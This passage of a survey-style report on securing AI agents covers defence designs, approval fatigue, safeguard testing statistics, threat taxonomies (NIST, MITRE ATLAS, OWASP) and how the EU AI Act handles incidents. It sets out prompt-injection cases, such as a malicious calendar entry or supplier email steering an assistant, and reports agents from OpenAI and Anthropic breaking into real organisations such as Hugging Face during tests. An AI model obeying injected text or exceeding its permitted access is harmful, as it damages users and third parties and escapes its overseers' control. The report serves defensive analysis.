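The same paper presents a small programming language for agents, with a machine-checked proof of a property called noninterference. This means, roughly, that changing a program's untrusted input can't change the probabilities of its trusted results, though it may affect whether the program finishes. The proof covers the interpreter that actually calls the model, so there is no separate version in which a programmer could introduce a mistake. Developers still have to decide which data to trust.

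### The cost in usefulness

Restrictions remove some of the flexibility that makes agents attractive. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* describes seven features of an agent that a developer can make more or less flexible, including its tools, its memory and the data it accepts. More flexibility in any of them generally gives an attacker more opportunities. A chatbot with no tools is safer than an agent that can install any tool it finds, but can do less.

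The loss is greatest when the agent must read something before it knows what to do. If a user asks an assistant to carry out the tasks in a colleague's email, a planning model that never sees the email can't write the plan. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) makes a similar objection about agents that work with databases. Existing protective designs limit these agents to queries developers wrote in advance, so the developers have to predict all the data future tasks will need. The paper proposes letting agents write their own queries and controlling which results reach the model.

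CaMeL's score on AgentDojo suggests the loss can be modest for everyday office tasks. It could be larger elsewhere, since AgentDojo's tasks are fairly short and mostly clear from the start. A company can also vary the restrictions by task. An assistant that answers questions about public documents needs few, while one that pays invoices can work from a fixed plan because the steps are nearly always the same.

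*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes six designs that give up different amounts of flexibility. In the strictest, the model only translates the user's request into one of a set of approved actions and never sees its results. Another has the model plan its tool calls before it reads any untrusted data, which allows a much wider range of tasks but protects less well.

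### Approval fatigue

People stop reading approval requests when there are too many of them. Suppose a coding agent asks for permission 50 times a day and one request in 5,000 comes from an attack. The developer would approve harmless requests for about 100 working days before seeing a dangerous one, and by then would have little reason to expect it. Some users turn approval off. In Claude for Chrome, this let a malicious extension start tasks silently.

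A sandbox lets an agent ask for permission less often, because the agent can act freely inside it and needs permission only to act outside it. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission requests in Claude Code by 84% in its internal use. With the same reduction, the developer in the example above would get 8 requests a day instead of 50 and could reasonably be expected to read them.

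Auto mode replaces many of the remaining approval requests with a classifier's decision. A classifier isn't subject to fatigue, but an attacker can deceive it, and every user's copy may have the same weakness. The defence therefore partly depends again on recognising attacks rather than limiting their damage. It makes sense to keep a person involved as well for payments, deletions and messages to strangers.

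### Attacks that use only permitted actions

Some attacks work without breaking any of the agent's rules. In an example from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. The assistant fixes its plan before it reads the calendar, so a malicious calendar entry can't make it call another tool or write to someone else. The entry can still change the text of the email, so the boss may receive a false or insulting message from the user's own account.

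The problem is worse when the agent's job is to make a judgement. An agent that ranks job applicants has to read the applications, and its ranking has to depend on what they say. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) tries to define what should not influence such a decision. If q is the user's request, d is the untrusted material and J(q, d) is the agent's decision, then

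J(q, d) = J(q, d′)

whenever d′ differs from d only by manipulation that is irrelevant to the task. Adding a hidden sentence that tells the agent to choose an applicant should not change the ranking, while adding a real qualification may.

This goal is clear, but no interpreter can check it by following labels, because someone has to decide what is relevant. A hidden command is easy to classify, but it is much harder to tell whether an applicant's boast about being "the ideal candidate", which can also sway human recruiters, is information or manipulation.

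The model's own resistance matters most when an attack can succeed without using a tool, as it may when a model writes compliance documents. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks on models doing this work. The average success rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% for the older GPT-4o, and between 83.8% and 89.7% for three small open-weight models. Sonnet 5's rate varied widely by type of attack. It almost never obeyed direct orders to override its task or leak data, and at most 5% of attempts to make it omit information succeeded, so other kinds of attack must account for most of its failures.

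Developers can limit the damage from an agent's bad judgement by capping the value of purchases, delaying actions that are hard to reverse, or having the agent show the passages on which it based a decision. If an agent ranks applicants wrongly, for example, a delay or the cited passages won't correct the ranking, but they give someone a chance to notice the error before rejection letters are sent.

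### How much testing the defences have had

It would help to know which safeguard works best against each kind of attack, but in most cases nobody has measured this. Truong-Le and colleagues found 452 distinct safeguards in the literature, and 660 cases in which a source linked a particular safeguard to a particular attack. Researchers had directly tested only 278 of these links, or 42%. The review rated the protection they found as follows:

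| Result | Links | Share of those tested |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: little of the attack's success remained | 32 | 11.5% |
| Partial: the attack became weaker, but important gaps remained | 107 | 38.5% |
| Limited: the protection was weak, indirect or easily lost | 139 | 50.0% |

Strong protection therefore makes up less than 5% of the proposed links. The other 382 links are untested, but some may still be effective. For example, an access limit may stop an attack it was never tested against, because the agent lacks the permission the attack requires.

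Like the review's count of attacks, these figures depend on judgement. The two coders first listed 412 and 218 safeguards, with 172 in common, and agreed on which part of the system a safeguard protects in 41% of the cases they compared. Even so, only a very different reading of the sources would turn 32 strong results into a majority.

Most of the safeguards (247 of 452) try to stop an attack before it takes effect by preventing hostile content or components from getting in or being used, for example with lists of permitted tools. Another 141 detect attacks, 48 contain the damage, 14 repair what an attack has changed, and only 2 support recovery afterwards, for example by warning other users or withdrawing stolen credentials. Recovery matters particularly for planted memories and malicious skills, which remain in an agent until someone removes them.

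## How standards, laws and incident reports have followed the attacks

Few people responsible for protecting AI systems read research papers about attacks. They rely on threat lists from public bodies and industry groups, and increasingly on legal requirements. Early lists described attacks on a model, and newer ones also cover the tools, memory and permissions around it. But European law still mostly uses the older vocabulary, and its incident-reporting rules are poorly suited to agents.

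### Threat lists

In NIST's March 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues cover older attacks thoroughly and discuss indirect prompt injection at length. They suggest that designers assume such injection is possible whenever a model processes untrusted input. They give the security of agents only two paragraphs, which describe research on it as still in its early stages. That description was fair at the time, three months before researchers disclosed EchoLeak.

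The taxonomy also defines its field as attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, which leaves out some simpler ones. Kiribuchi and colleagues found no entry for malicious code that is hidden in a model file and runs when someone loads the model. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, report that more than 100 malicious models were found on Hugging Face in early 2024, and that attackers were still exploiting the same weakness a year later. They consider ordinary hacking often more practical than the mathematical attacks that dominate the research literature, provided the attacker can get into the AI system.

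MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that does research for the government, describes attacks from the intruder's point of view in its ATLAS catalogue. The catalogue divides attacks into steps, such as gaining access or stealing credentials, and illustrates them with case studies. MITRE (2021) listed 30 techniques and 15 case studies. By September 2025 the catalogue had grown to 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). Eleven of the 15 entries added that month concern agents, including the poisoning of an agent's memory and the theft of credentials from its settings. MITRE also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation". The new name fits the attacks better, because an attacker can mislead an agent into misusing a tool that works correctly.

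The July 2026 edition of MITRE's *ATLAS* marks whether a technique applies to predictive AI, generative AI, agents or ordinary company systems. It also has a category for attackers who move from one system to another inside a victim's network. MITRE notes that agents are valuable targets for such attackers because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

ATLAS has kept up with agents better than the NIST taxonomy, partly because companies that face attacks contribute to it. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project with firms such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and a switch to monthly releases. MITRE also analyses incidents as they happen. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes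 how a team mapped incidents involving the OpenClaw agent to find the steps that attackers depend on most.

Since September 2025, ATLAS has also graded the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. The grades help a company decide which techniques to defend against first. But one real incident is enough for the top grade, so the grades don't show how common a technique is.

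OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of common website flaws, publishes separate top-ten lists for language models and for agents. The 2025 list for language models includes prompt injection, leaks of sensitive information and "excessive agency" (giving a model more power to act than it needs). Model theft had its own entry in the 2023 edition, but the 2025 edition moved it into a broader entry on excessive use of resources. Not long afterwards, American companies began to accuse Chinese ones of copying their models on an industrial scale. The list for agents, published in December 2025, mostly covers the system around the model, including misuse of tools, abuse of identities and privileges, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, and rogue agents. Kiribuchi and colleagues find the language-model list clear and practical, but note that it gives little detail about what an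 attacker must be able to do.

The Japan AI Safety Institute sorts attacks by technical method. Kiribuchi and colleagues at the institute had objected that the NIST taxonomy describes the same attack in several places if that attack serves several goals. Their 2025 guide listed eleven types of attack, and the institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026) adds a twelfth, the poisoning of documents that a model looks up while in use. No type is specific to agents, although the catalogue notes that prompt injection can compromise a whole system.

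The catalogue covers the theft of a model through millions of API queries but not through a hacked router or other network device, because a thief who breaks in that way doesn't interfere with training or with the model's inputs and outputs. This limit is reasonable for a specialist catalogue, since the institute assumes that companies already defend against ordinary hacking. But a company that treats the catalogue as a complete checklist could overlook such break-ins.

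### Article 15 and a hijacked agent

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their defences must address data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. These terms come from the first two phases of attacks and from evasion. The article doesn't mention prompt injection, tools or memory.

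The general requirement still seems to cover a hijacked agent, because a stranger who makes an assistant forward a contract has altered its use. A lawyer could also argue that a hostile email is an adversarial example, which the Act describes as an input designed to make a model err. That reading focuses on the model's mistake, but the damage depends largely on the agent's permissions. A developer could train the model to resist more attacks and still leave it with access to every company account.

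A more serious limit is that Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally qualify, because the Act lists recruitment among its sensitive uses. A general email assistant or coding agent normally would not, although many of the flaws disclosed since 2025 were in such products. The security requirement also assumes an outside attacker, but no outsider had manipulated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

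The high-risk requirements are not yet in force either. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths*, later amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. By then the wording of Article 15 will be three or four years old. Technical standards could specify what the article means for agents, but several of the relevant ones are still under development, according to the same paper.

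### The Commission and the research exemption

The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks of those models and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) described the first reported use of these powers in early September, when the Commission asked selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

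The summer's intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents then became the main test. On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the office had used its first requests to ask developers, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

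In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. But a Commission spokesperson said that it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

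The Act may not apply to these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both companies' agents were taking tests, so legal experts have questioned whether the Commission has authority over the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

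The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. The agents did attack real organisations, but neither company planned to test its agents on other people's servers. The Commission's case therefore looks strongest for models that were already on sale. It looks weaker for the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. If the exemption fully protects such models, the Act will not cover a developer's most capable systems while the developer knows least about how they behave.

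### Why agent incidents are hard to record

Regulators can judge an incident only from its records. The input and output may be enough to show what happened when an image classifier fails, but an agent's failure can extend over many steps. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, which draws on the views of 23 experts, finds that existing reporting schemes don't capture this. It recommends recording the agent's messages and reasoning, all the context it received, each change to its memory, the tools it used and their versions, and whose permissions it was using at each step.

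Replaying an incident may not reproduce it, because an agent can respond differently to the same input. If a hostile email succeeds in one run out of 20, an investigator who replays it 20 times has about a 36% chance (0.95<sup>20</sup>) of never seeing the attack succeed. This calculation assumes that the investigator can restore the same model, memory and tool results. Sometimes the investigator can't find a faulty component because each one worked as designed and the harm came from how they interacted.

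Detailed records can also fail to show what an action meant. A log may show that an agent clicked on part of a web page, but not that the click approved a payment. The paper recommends recording both the intended and the actual level of autonomy, because a developer may have designed the agent to ask for approval while the user had switched approval off.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, but it doesn't specify entries for tool calls, changes to memory or tasks passed between agents. Companies must keep these logs for at least six months, which is short for an attack that works through an agent's memory. If an assistant saves a false bank account number in March and uses it in October, the company may already have lawfully deleted the log that shows where the number came from.

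Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but only if harm results. A flaw like EchoLeak, which let outsiders steal files but is not known to have been exploited, would not have to be reported. This spares regulators too many minor reports, but it also deprives them of reports on near misses, which they could learn from before anyone is harmed. The reporting duty took effect on 2 August 2026, 16 months before the logging rules will apply to the first high-risk systems, so it is unclear how much the early reports could contain.

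More logging also creates risks. A compromised agent might alter its logs, and full records of what an agent read will often include personal data and trade secrets. An attacker could even target a company to force it to disclose confidential information in its incident report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests learning from European aviation law, which combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details and generally protects people who report from punishment.

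These difficulties make it harder to interpret the small number of documented attacks on agents in operation. The paper cites research showing that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, which probably explains much of why the number is so low. But a company that doesn't record what its agent read can't tell a successful injection from an ordinary mistake, so some attacks may be missing from the count.

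### Who can defend what

Dataset publishers and model developers have most of the means to defend against poisoned training data, but Vassilev and colleagues note that usually no single organisation controls all the data behind a large model. The company that uses the model can do the least, because it can't inspect parameters for a backdoor the way it could inspect open-source code for a flaw.

Smith and Ingram describe a less obvious gap, which can arise when developers compress a model, as they often do to run it on cheaper hardware. Researchers have built models whose harmful behaviour appears only after compression. The supplier's tests of the original model could miss this behaviour, and the company that compresses the model may assume those tests still apply.

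Responsibility is clearest when a model is copied through an API, because the provider decides what each answer reveals and who may query the model. Even then, resellers and cloud platforms may each see only part of a campaign, as noted in the US advisory on distillation. People whose records are in the training data depend entirely on the provider to protect them, and usually can't check what it has done.

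With AI agents, the means of defence are spread across many more parties. Suppose a firm uses an assistant to pay invoices, and hidden text in a supplier's email makes it send money to a criminal's account. The assistant uses one company's model, another company's software and a third company's payment tool.

| Party | What it could have done | What it may not have known |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trained the model to resist hostile text | Which tools and accounts the assistant could use |
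| Maker of the assistant | Kept the email from changing the payment plan | Which suppliers' accounts were genuine |
| Maker of the payment tool | Required confirmation for any new account | Whether the request came from the user or the email |
| The firm | Capped payments or allowed only known accounts | How easily the model could be misled |
| The employee | Checked the account number before approving | Anything the approval request left out |

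Each party could reasonably think another was handling the problem. The payment tool received a valid request with valid credentials, and the model provider never promised that its model would resist every attack. The firm had the most dependable control, since a list of permitted accounts works however badly the model is deceived. It may also have had the least expertise, and may have granted broad permissions because they made the assistant more useful.

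The AI Act places most duties on providers and some on deployers, the organisations that use a system. Toolmakers do not fit neatly into either group. For high-risk systems, Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers of tools and components to agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider needs. But it exempts suppliers who publish tools under a free and open-source licence, as many developers of MCP servers do. The exemption spares volunteers from obligations they could not meet, but it means that whoever connects their tools to an agent is responsible for checking them.
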